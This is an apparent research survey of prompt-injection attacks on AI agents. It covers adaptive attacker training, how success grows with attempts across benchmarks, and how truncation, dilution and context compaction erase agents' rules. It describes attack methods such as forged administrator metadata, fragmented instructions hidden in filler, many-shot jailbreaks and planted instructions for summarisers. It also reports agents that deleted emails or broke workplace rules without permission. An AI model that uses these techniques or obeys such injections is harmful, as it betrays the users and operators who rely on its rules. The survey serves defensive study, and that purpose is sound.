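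An attacker that transfers even weakly to a new model has a starting point for further training, which an attacker trained directly on that model lacks. The Terra attacker broke 35.5% of cases on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 within ten attempts, and 82.3% after more training on that model. The improved attacker broke 73.9% of cases on Muse Spark 1.3, which it had not been trained on and which Meta had described as more resistant to injection.

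Attackers become outdated if nobody retrains them. Kurakin and colleagues tried Siren, which they describe as the only openly available adaptive attacker with reproducible results, and it had very little success even on an older generation of models.

### Searching on a copy

A service could try to stop these searches by blocking any account that submits too many suspicious requests. This works against someone who has to test every candidate on the victim's own system, as the attacker in AutoDojo does. It doesn't stop an attacker who can build a similar system elsewhere by renting the same model under their own account, installing any public defence and guessing the system prompt. The victim's logs may then contain only the injection that works, however many attempts the search took.

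OpenAI demonstrated this on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that takes requests over Slack. Its attacking model, GPT-Red, received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation before attacking the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, making the agent order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. The successful attack included false metadata that marked the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

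The simulation closely matched the real system, but an outsider's copy may not. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's tools or hidden instructions has to rely on an override found on the copy also working on the real system. A model provider can still look for such searches across all its customers, but a limit on the victim's account counts only the attempts made on that account.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

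*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI used self-play to train the attacker, GPT-Red, together with the models that defend against it. Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching a user's files. The software chooses a defending model, a goal for the attacker, and one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email. GPT-Red usually receives the user's latest message and the original text at that place.

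GPT-Red writes an injection into a file, submits it to the defender and gets back a record of what the defender did. It sometimes also receives the defender's token probabilities and comments from judge models, which is more feedback than most real attackers would have. It can revise the file and try again as often as time allows, but only the final version is scored. GPT-Red earns a reward if that version works and stays within the editing limits, while the defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. Training then updates both models.

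Each query is more useful when the attacker can see the earlier results. In a test with an untrained attacker, repeatedly revising one candidate succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red also learned search techniques of its own. In one exercise, the defender had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red asked questions that each eliminated many of the remaining numbers. Halving the possibilities each time finds a four-digit PIN in at most 14 questions, while guessing one PIN at a time takes about 5,000 guesses on average.

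When the researchers trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against only one defender, it tended to repeat a single kind of attack. They therefore trained it against many defenders with different weaknesses. In an early run with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, so GPT-Red had learned to adapt to its target.

GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI keeps it for internal use.

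### GPT-Red against people and earlier models

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 injection contest, while human attackers did so in 13%. Training explains only part of the difference, because ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people with a single untested attack and much better when it could query the defender. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

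In another test, GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5 tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten new scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easy ones, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red went on to succeed in harder ones.

GPT-Red also discovered the forged-reasoning attack independently of Ye and colleagues. It found simple overrides early in training, and found these more complex forgeries only after the defenders had learned to resist the simple overrides.

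### What the defender gained

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from GPT-Red. Controlled experiments on a smaller model suggest that a trained attacker is a better source of injections than a fixed one. Defenders that faced an attacker in self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than those that faced an untrained model, even when that model could query them.

Resistance to forged-reasoning attacks rose from 5.2% in GPT-5.1 to 95.9% in GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also withstood all the human attacks from the 2025 contest, after the researchers corrected one grading error. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI reports no loss of general ability and no increase in refusals of legitimate requests.

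When GPT-Red attacked the contest scenarios again, fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. This can't be compared with the earlier 84%, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts.

GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, where its resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The researchers had trained it on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for these tests, along with several whole datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Some of the remaining failures are grading errors or ambiguous cases, and the tests left out the external safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness is far from solved, and that GPT-Red has had less training on images, longer conversations and jailbreaks.

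Most of this evidence comes from the company that trained both models, and many of the tests use the attacker whose injections GPT-5.6 learned from. Yin and colleagues provide an outside check. Their attacker, with only 4 billion parameters, broke most cases on GPT-5.6-Luna and nearly half on GPT-5.6-Terra within ten attempts. They set the models to medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly high effort and different tasks, so both sets of results can be right. But GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red clearly doesn't fully carry over to an attacker trained by someone else.

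## How success grows with the number of attempts

An attacker whose injection fails can usually try again. If an injection works once in 200 tries, a tester who tries it once will probably conclude that the defence holds, but an attacker who tries it 1,000 times will almost certainly get through.

### The formula for independent attempts

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a given case, such as one user task combined with one attacker goal. The attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

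1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance per attempt (*p*) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The chance of success grows almost in proportion to *k* at first and levels off as it approaches 100%. The attacker has a 50% chance of success after about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 69 attempts when *p* is 1% and about 690 when it is 0.1%. If a defence cuts *p* to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and says its own training against injections aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

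The assumption of independence best fits an attacker who repeatedly submits the same text in fresh sessions, relying on the randomness of the model's replies. The formula doesn't cover an attacker who revises the text after each failure to make later attempts more likely to succeed.

In a benchmark, *p* differs between cases. Suppose the average *p* is 10%, so the success rate on the first attempt is 10%, and the attacker gets ten attempts per case. If *p* is 10% in every case, the attacker breaks 65% of them. If *p* is 20% in half the cases and zero in the rest, the attacker breaks 45%. If one case in ten always breaks and the others never do, the attacker breaks 10%, and more attempts won't help.

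Differences in *p* between cases can only lower the overall success rate. The curve 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* gets flatter as *p* rises, because its second derivative, −*k*(*k* − 1)(1 − *p*)^(*k*−2), is never positive. Its average across cases is therefore at most its value at the average *p* (Jensen's inequality). Raising *p* in an easy case, where the attack would probably have succeeded anyway, helps the attacker less than lowering *p* by the same amount in a hard case hurts.

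Putting the average first-attempt rate into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on what repetition could achieve. If an adaptive attack exceeds that limit, revising the text must have helped the attacker.

### Repeating and revising in BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* allows this comparison because the first attempt at each task uses an existing injection unchanged, in most cases one from a real website. If an attempt fails, the software resets the test environment, revises the injection using the agent's response, and tries again, up to 64 attempts in total.

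Against GPT-5.5, 5 of the 1,024 original injections worked, or 0.49%. Repeating each of them 64 times could be expected to break at most

1 − (1 − 0.0049)^64 ≈ 27%

of the tasks. Five successes give only a rough estimate of the rate, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 1.1%, which would raise the ceiling to about 52%. The search actually broke 65.23%, so revision must have helped.

The same calculation for all seven agents gives mixed results:

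| Agent | First attempt | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling at upper limit of *p* | ASR within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 52% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 56% | 78.81% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 56% | 95.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 87% | 30.66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% | 92.87% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 93% | 95.02% |
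| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 97% | 93.55% |

Revision clearly helped against the first three agents. Against Sonnet 5 the search did much worse than the ceiling, so the argument used for GPT-5.5 can't show whether revision helped. If the 21 original injections that worked would always work and the other 1,003 never would, repetition would stay at 2.05%, and all the additional successes would be due to revision. If every injection had a 2.05% chance on each try, plain repetition would have beaten the search. Running each original injection 64 times would show which case is closer to the truth.

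For the last three agents, the ceiling is so close to 100% that almost no result could convincingly exceed it, so a smaller budget gives a better test. After eight attempts on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the search had broken 78.91% of tasks, while repetition could have broken at most 28%, or 36% at the upper limit of *p*, so revision helped there too.

The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. The search broke 284 of them on all seven agents, although it attacked each agent separately. If success on one agent were independent of success on the others, the expected number would be about 127. The search broke about 314 tasks on Sonnet 5, and roughly nine in ten of those also broke on every other agent. As with GPT-5.5, success on Sonnet 5 varied with the goal, at 40.57% for answer-only tasks and 7.90% for those that required a change in an application.

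### What a detector adds

*BrowseSafe++* also tested Flash-Lite behind BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector trained on the benchmark. The detector checks each page before the agent reads it and replaces any page it flags with a notice. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, which sounds close to a solution, but the search found ways around it:

| Attempts | ASR without detector | ASR with detector |
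|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

With the detector, the attacker had broken 69.63% of tasks after 16 attempts. They needed between 16 and 64 attempts to match what eight achieved without it, or two to eight times as many. The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages and reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

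Each of the first eight attempts in the search broke, on average, about 11% of the remaining tasks. The figure fell to about 3% for attempts 9 to 16 and to about 1.3% after that. The easiest tasks break first, so the remaining ones are harder, and the information gained from failed attempts wasn't enough to offset this.

### The agent-swarm study

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their attackers a larger budget and varied the attacking model. In each of their 100 scenarios, the attacker tries to get the model to make one call to a tool unrelated to the user's task. The scenarios draw on 249 tools in 53 fields. The injection arrives in the response to the last tool call of the user's task, and the attack succeeds only if the model makes the attacker's call in its next turn.

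Unusually, most of the calls the attacker wants are harmless. Kurakin and colleagues used them to test whether a model ignores instructions from a source without authority. If the goal were openly malicious, a model might fall for the injection but still refuse because it recognised the harm. They add that an attacker could chain harmless steps into a harmful attack. For example, listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they amount to ransomware.

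The eight teams of two agents had 320 attempts per scenario and started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the Gemini models, so the results don't describe Google's products. The target model reasoned at length before acting, and the attacker couldn't see its reasoning.

These are the attack resistance rates (ARR@k):

| Model under attack | 3.6 Flash attacking, k = 150 | 3.7 Flash attacking, k = 150 | 3.8 Flash attacking, k = 150 | 4 Argon attacking, k = 150 | 4 Argon attacking, k = 320 |
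|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 13% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 77% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The three open-weight models at the bottom offered almost no resistance to any attacker.

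Average resistance across the seven models was 42% against 3.6 Flash, 42% against 3.7 Flash, 39% against 3.8 Flash and 23% against Argon. Most of the drop came with Argon, so resistance didn't fall steadily with each new version. The fourth row is the most worrying for a tester, because anyone who had tested Argon only with the Flash models would have reported perfect resistance after 150 attempts. Open-weight attackers did little better. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of scenarios, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash broke none.

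Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's skill as an attacker correlates with its skill in other kinds of hacking. They compared five models' success as attackers with their scores on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Argon led on both by a wide margin, but the rankings of the other four don't match well. Small differences in these results mean little, because the paper gives 3.6 Flash's resistance to attacks by 3.8 Flash as 11% in one set of results and 17% in another.

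### Did the later attempts get better?

The two columns for Argon as attacker allow a rough check on whether the swarm improved as it went. Suppose that each attempt had a fixed chance of success, which may differ between scenarios. Resistance of 87% after 150 attempts then implies at least

0.87^(320/150) ≈ 74%

after 320, for the same reason as before. The actual figure was 66%. For Gemini 3.7 Flash the calculation gives at least 8%, against an actual 6%, and for 3.8 Flash it gives 10%, which is what the study found.

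In the detector test, progress slowed sharply as the easy tasks ran out. Here it stayed steady, and against Argon it seems to have sped up, as one would expect if the agents were learning from each other's results. Against Argon, the agents broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 attempts and 21 in the next 170, but chance could explain the difference.

Attackers also carried what they learned from one scenario to the next. In most runs, the researchers froze the stock of strategies, but in another test the attackers began with an empty stock and added to it after each success. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with 150 attempts per scenario, resistance was 34% with the prepared stock, 35% with an empty stock that stayed empty, and 5% with one that grew. An attacker who has already broken many similar systems can therefore do much more with the same number of attempts. An ARR@k that counts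 attempts on each scenario separately doesn't measure this advantage.

An attacker's success also depends on the feedback it gets from each attempt. When 3.8 Flash could read the reasoning of the model it was attacking, Argon's resistance fell from 100% to 92%, and the resistance of another copy of 3.8 Flash fell from 73% to 61%.

### The Gray Swan competition

People who search for attacks by hand show the same gap between success per attempt and success per case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of their 271,588 distinct attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

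Success was harder than in most tests, because in nearly all scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. In other ways the rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation before writing and knew exactly which action to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

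The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts, or about 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, the formula would predict that participants would break the model in about 80% of scenarios. The actual share was less than half that, probably because some scenarios were much harder than others and participants didn't spread their attempts evenly.

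For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked. This is consistent with a formula that levels off, because the formula counts each case once, while the competition counted every distinct success, including further successes in a scenario that had already been broken.

The attempts were also not independent. For some models the count rose faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when somebody found an effective approach and reused it. One participant contributed close variants of a single attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Someone who starts with such an attack will succeed much sooner than the average success rate per attempt suggests.

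### Attempt counts in developers' system cards

Some developers now publish success rates by number of attempts in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic has published several sets of figures for its Claude Opus models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat those for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The July 2026 figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 appear in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The last column gives the ceiling from the formula if every case had the average *p*:

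| Model and test | 1 attempt | Several attempts | Ceiling with equal *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| | | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5, later Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

Only the last two rows come from the same test, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% doesn't measure how much the models improved.

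Every result is below its ceiling, the rate expected if every attempt had the same chance of success, and the gap widens with more attempts. On Opus 4.5, the success rate was close to the ceiling after ten attempts but 36 points below it after 100, so some of Gray Swan's cases must have been very hard to break. If a developer published only the single-attempt rate of 4.7%, readers couldn't tell whether 100 attempts would break nearly all the cases or only a few.

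The model's environment matters as much as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, where the model reasoned at length, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with Anthropic's extra safeguards enabled.

Opus 5 has the best results in the July comparison. Attackers broke it within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* adds that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, though with a sample of that size the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic has released newer models since July, which these figures don't cover.

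Two models appear in both this comparison and *BrowseSafe++*. Within 15 attempts, attacks in Anthropic's test succeeded against Sonnet 5 in 5.9% of cases and against GPT-5.5 in 20.8%. If *p* stayed fixed in each case, 64 attempts would succeed in at most 23% and 63% of cases. *BrowseSafe++* found 31% and 65%. The tasks and attackers were different, and two models are too few to rule out coincidence. Still, the number of attempts could account for most of the gap between 5.9% and 31% for Sonnet 5, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

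### Near-zero and high scores for the same model

Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transferred from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Yet the swarm broke Gemini 4 Argon, their most robust model, in 34% of scenarios. These results can both be true because the transferred attacks are a fixed set of texts, while the swarm could search for new ones.

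Part of the explanation is the number of attempts. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 fixed injections against a model and all of them fail. The success rate could still be 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 320 attempts per case could break up to 62% of cases, even without learning anything from the failures.

Collections of old attacks are also weak tests of new models, because the attacks in them were collected for working on other models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. No attack that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

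The overall score for Opus 4.5 was 2.5%, or about 67 successes. Attacks that had broken a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time, so probably at least about a third of those successes came from the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5 itself. The score depends heavily on which models the attackers had searched against. It would have been zero if the collection had included only attacks found on Qwen, and at least 50% if it had included only those found on Opus 4.5.

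Selecting which attacks to use can also raise the success rate greatly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which just over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks succeeded, or about 3%, against agents built from 22 models. A benchmark built from that data then reached nearly 100% success on every agent tested.

Such collections also become less effective once developers can train against them. Gray Swan shared the attacks on each company's models with that company, which helps fix known weaknesses. But if those attacks rarely succeed afterwards, that may only mean the company has fixed those particular weaknesses. A search starts from the current model and uses each response to look for texts that the training missed.

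The difference in goals may also explain some of the gap. The competition's goals were harmful actions, while the swarm's were mostly harmless, so Argon may have resisted some of the transferred attacks because it recognised the harm. Running the swarm on the competition's scenarios would show how much of Argon's low score is due to the harmful goals.

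## How long contexts weaken or erase the boundary

A model may stop following an instruction late in a long session even if nobody has attacked it. People usually call this forgetting, a word that covers three different problems. In truncation, the software removes the instruction so that the rest fits in the context window. In dilution, the instruction stays in the window but influences the output less as other text accumulates. In compaction, an agent replaces its history with a summary that omits or alters the instruction. Training a model to respect trusted text can help with dilution, but not when the model no longer receives the text.

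### Truncation

A conversation has less room than the advertised context window suggests. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, calculates the room as

available budget = context window − fixed overhead − reserved output.

The conversation history shares the context window with the model's reply and with overhead, which includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the latest request. For example, a window of 128,000 tokens with 20,000 of overhead and 8,000 reserved for the reply leaves 100,000 for the history. If the history grows to 130,000 tokens, software that keeps only the newest text drops the oldest 30,000, including any rule the user gave at the start.

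Several agent frameworks now protect the system prompt, so the rules most at risk are those stored elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent histories from two frameworks, varying how full the context window was and where the software kept a rule. Rules always survived in protected system state, but the same rules in ordinary history disappeared, were weakened, or survived only because the software exceeded its token budget. The recorded histories had not overflowed in their original runs, so the replay doesn't show how often rules are lost or weakened in practice.

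In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow a rule after software shortens their history. Each agent received a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and was asked to take the forbidden action after the history had been shortened. Agents broke the rule in 38% of cases when the software kept only the newest text, but never when it also kept the oldest turn, which contained the rule.

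An outsider can cause truncation by supplying a very long log or email. The text needn't contain any instruction, so a filter that looks for injections may not flag it. Losing a rule doesn't always lead to harm, though. In a separate test of behaviour, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe actions in 90 trials. A missing rule matters only if the agent later has a reason to do what the rule forbade, and Chen's scenarios always included such a reason.

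Developers can prevent this kind of loss by reserving part of the window for rules, checking before every model call that all of them fit, and stopping the agent if they don't.

### Dilution

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on a simulated software fault. At turn 2, the model read a file of eight formatting rules, three requirements and five prohibitions. At a turn between 5 and 25, it had to write a report that all eight rules applied to. In some of the 4,416 trials, the software also added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in total.

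Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included a required incident number. The sequences never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, far below the limits of most current models, so truncation can't explain the drop.

Gamage's evidence is narrower than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions weaken in long contexts while requirements persist. The large drop on Mistral was for only one of the five prohibitions, and Gamage did not test whether prohibitions that matter for security weaken at the same rate. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules at any length. The models also received the rules in a file, although the paper presents the results as being about system prompts. Rules in a real system prompt might weaken less, since the prompt's position at the start helps the model recognise its role.

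Length may not be the main cause either. On two other models, Gamage replaced the cloud tools with neutral monitoring tools whose descriptions were slightly longer. In this comparison, the content of the cloud descriptions accounted for 62–100% of the added failures.

An attacker who can register tools with an agent could exploit this without writing a single instruction. A developer can respond by loading only the tools a task needs and repeating the rules during the session. Gamage reports that repeating the rules restores compliance, but it is hard to know when to do so. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban is estimated to fall below half at turn 10.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 to 16.7.

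### Where the injection appears in a task

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, varied the position of the attacker's text instead. An agent using GPT-4o-mini worked through 20 scenarios, with the injection in the output of its first, second, third, fourth or fifth tool call. The full study had 460 trials, but each row below has only 20:

| Tool output with the injection | Trials where the agent read it | Trials where it obeyed | ASR |
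|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The attack success rate (ASR) fell steeply when the injection was placed later, mostly because the agent finished its task before reaching it. No scenario needed more than three tools, and many needed only one. When the agent did read the injection, it followed it in 12 of 18, 4 of 7 and 2 of 7 trials at the first three positions. These samples are too small to show that an injection loses influence when it arrives later. Allowing the agent three, five or seven turns made almost no difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection at any position, partly because it often answered without calling a tool.

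Rashidi suggests that checking only the first tool output would have covered 12 of the 18 successful attacks. This would be a poor defence in practice, because an attacker could put the injected text in a later output, which agents with longer tasks would reach.

### When extra length helps the attacker

A long context also has room for more of the attacker's material. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a 2024 paper by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, studied attacks that fill the prompt with examples of an assistant answering prohibited requests. The model tends to continue the pattern, and the attack becomes more likely to succeed as the attacker adds examples. Unlike irrelevant text, these extra tokens all demonstrate the behaviour the attacker wants.

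The attack in *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses irrelevant text. It splits an instruction into two fragments, for example one that mentions a confidential report and another that mentions a recipient. It hides both in filler text and ends with a general cue to combine them, so no single piece contains the whole instruction. A language model then revises the fragments and the cue using scores and comments on what the agent did.

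They tested seven models in email, GitHub and Slack environments, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal for each model. The main comparison was a similar search that kept the instruction in one piece and added no filler. These are the attack success rates for four of the models and the average for all seven:

| Model | Whole instruction, no filler | Fragments, 2,000 tokens of filler | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
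|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 51.9% | 53.1% | 58.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 55.6% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Average of all seven | 32.8% | 54.1% | 56.4% | 61.4% | 60.8% |

Most of the gain came with the first 2,000 tokens of filler. Increasing the filler to 8,000 tokens added about seven points to the average, and increasing it to 16,000 added nothing more. Fragmenting the instruction wasn't always the best choice. On Ministral-3-14B, a different search that kept the instruction whole reached 84.0%, compared with at most 63.0% for fragments.

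Lee and colleagues tested filler and fragments separately on the four models that had gained most. A whole instruction succeeded in 29.3% of cases without filler and 25.3% with 8,000 tokens of it. Fragments never succeeded without filler, but succeeded in 75.3% of cases with it. The attack doesn't seem to work by diluting the trusted prompt, since filler would then have helped the whole instruction too. The attack also needed the search, because fixed fragments in long text succeeded in an average of only 5.1% of cases across the seven models.

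Both searches could run the target up to 129 times per case, but runs with long filler use many more tokens. At 8,000 tokens of filler, 129 runs put more than a million tokens of filler into the agent's input, while 129 whole injections of 200 tokens each would add about 26,000. The system prompt and tool descriptions add tokens to both totals, so the ratio between the full totals would be smaller. The comparison of 61.4% with 32.8% is still by attempt rather than by token, and an attacker with a fixed token allowance could have tested more whole instructions.

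The fragments can be in different documents. One version of the attack spread them over separate tool outputs, repeated them and added an opening hint. It succeeded in 47.6% of cases with 16,000 tokens of filler. A filter that checks one output at a time might never receive a complete instruction.

### What summaries leave out

Compaction usually begins when the context window is about 90–95% full. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, followed agents through long programming tasks with three rules against cheating: agents could not copy the reference program, access the internet, or derive the new program from the old one.

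On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the one before, so a lost rule rarely returns. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

An ordinary performance test can easily miss the loss of rules during compaction, because an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, while the rules exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found that more frequent compaction barely changed the scores of two models with million-token windows. They also found that cheating in their runs began before the first compaction, so the lost rules can't explain why it started.

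Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, provide clearer evidence that losing a rule can change behaviour. Their experiment followed a reported incident in February 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, deleted emails belonging to an alignment director at Meta who had told it to confirm before acting. Wang and colleagues asked an agent using gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had dropped the instruction. When the user restated the instruction in the next message, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell to 13.

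Estimates of how many instructions survive summarisation vary widely. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% across their main tests, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' constraints survived the next summary in 44 real coding sessions. The 17% comes mostly from smaller open models summarising about 100,000 tokens, often stitched together from separate conversations. The 81% includes many feature requirements, of which summaries lost only 6.2%, compared with 36.8% of instructions about what not to do or touch.

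Chen found a similar difference between kinds of rule. Across seven models, compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but only 6 for safety norms such as not disclosing secrets, which the models often follow without being told. Compaction therefore most weakens the rules that a developer adds for one application.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke a rule in 7% of cases when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's.

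### Attacks on the summary

An attacker can try to make the summary omit a rule, either by adding bulk text or by planting an instruction for the summariser. If this works, the agent acts without the trusted instruction because the summary left it out. This is close to what Becker's definition describes.

On average, Chen's fixed attacks were no more effective than ordinary compaction. Agents broke the rules in 26% of cases after bulk text and 28% after a planted instruction, compared with 30% without an attack. Some models did become more vulnerable. GLM-5.1's violation rate rose from 0% to 22% after the planted instruction.

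Searching for better wording helped the attacker more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resisted the fixed instruction completely, but the best wording Chen tried raised its violation rate to 65%. Part of this came from the long document containing the instruction, since the document alone had produced a rate of 40%. The 65% figure is also somewhat higher than it would be on new cases, because Chen chose the best wording using the same cases on which the result was reported.

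Summaries can also gain instructions, as in the self-written ones that OpenAI reported.

### Keeping rules out of the summary

The most direct repair, which Chen calls pinning, is to store the rules separately and copy them back word for word after each compaction. Pinning reduced violations to 0% on all seven models, with and without the fixed attacks, and added about 47 tokens each time. Putting the rules in a system message that the software never summarises worked equally well, but this isn't possible for a rule the user gives halfway through a session.

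The software also has to recognise which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a running list of rules, which the software attached to every summary. The list retained more than 90% of the rules in each of three settings, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%. Because the small model doesn't read tool outputs, rules on a web page can't enter the list unless the user pastes them into a message.

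Pinning ensures that the model receives the rules, but the model can still disobey them. When Chen added a recent message that imitated the operator and cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rules as impossible to override only reduced the rate to 10%. Chen argues that a genuine change to the rules has to arrive through a channel outside the token sequence, where an attacker's text can't imitate it.

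## What theory says about an attacker with no budget limit

Every experiment so far stopped at some budget, such as 35 searched tokens or 320 attempts. A model that resists at that budget might fail at ten times as much, or might never fail. Theorists have tried to settle this by removing the limit on the attacker's text. They have proved that an override exists under certain assumptions about the model, but this doesn't prove that an attacker can find one.

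### A simplified example

Imagine a model whose output is a blend of two kinds of text, one that respects the developer's instructions and one that ignores them. Before the attacker writes anything, the odds of the second kind are one in a million. As the model reads the attacker's text, the odds change according to Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the text under the unwanted behaviour / its probability under the wanted behaviour).

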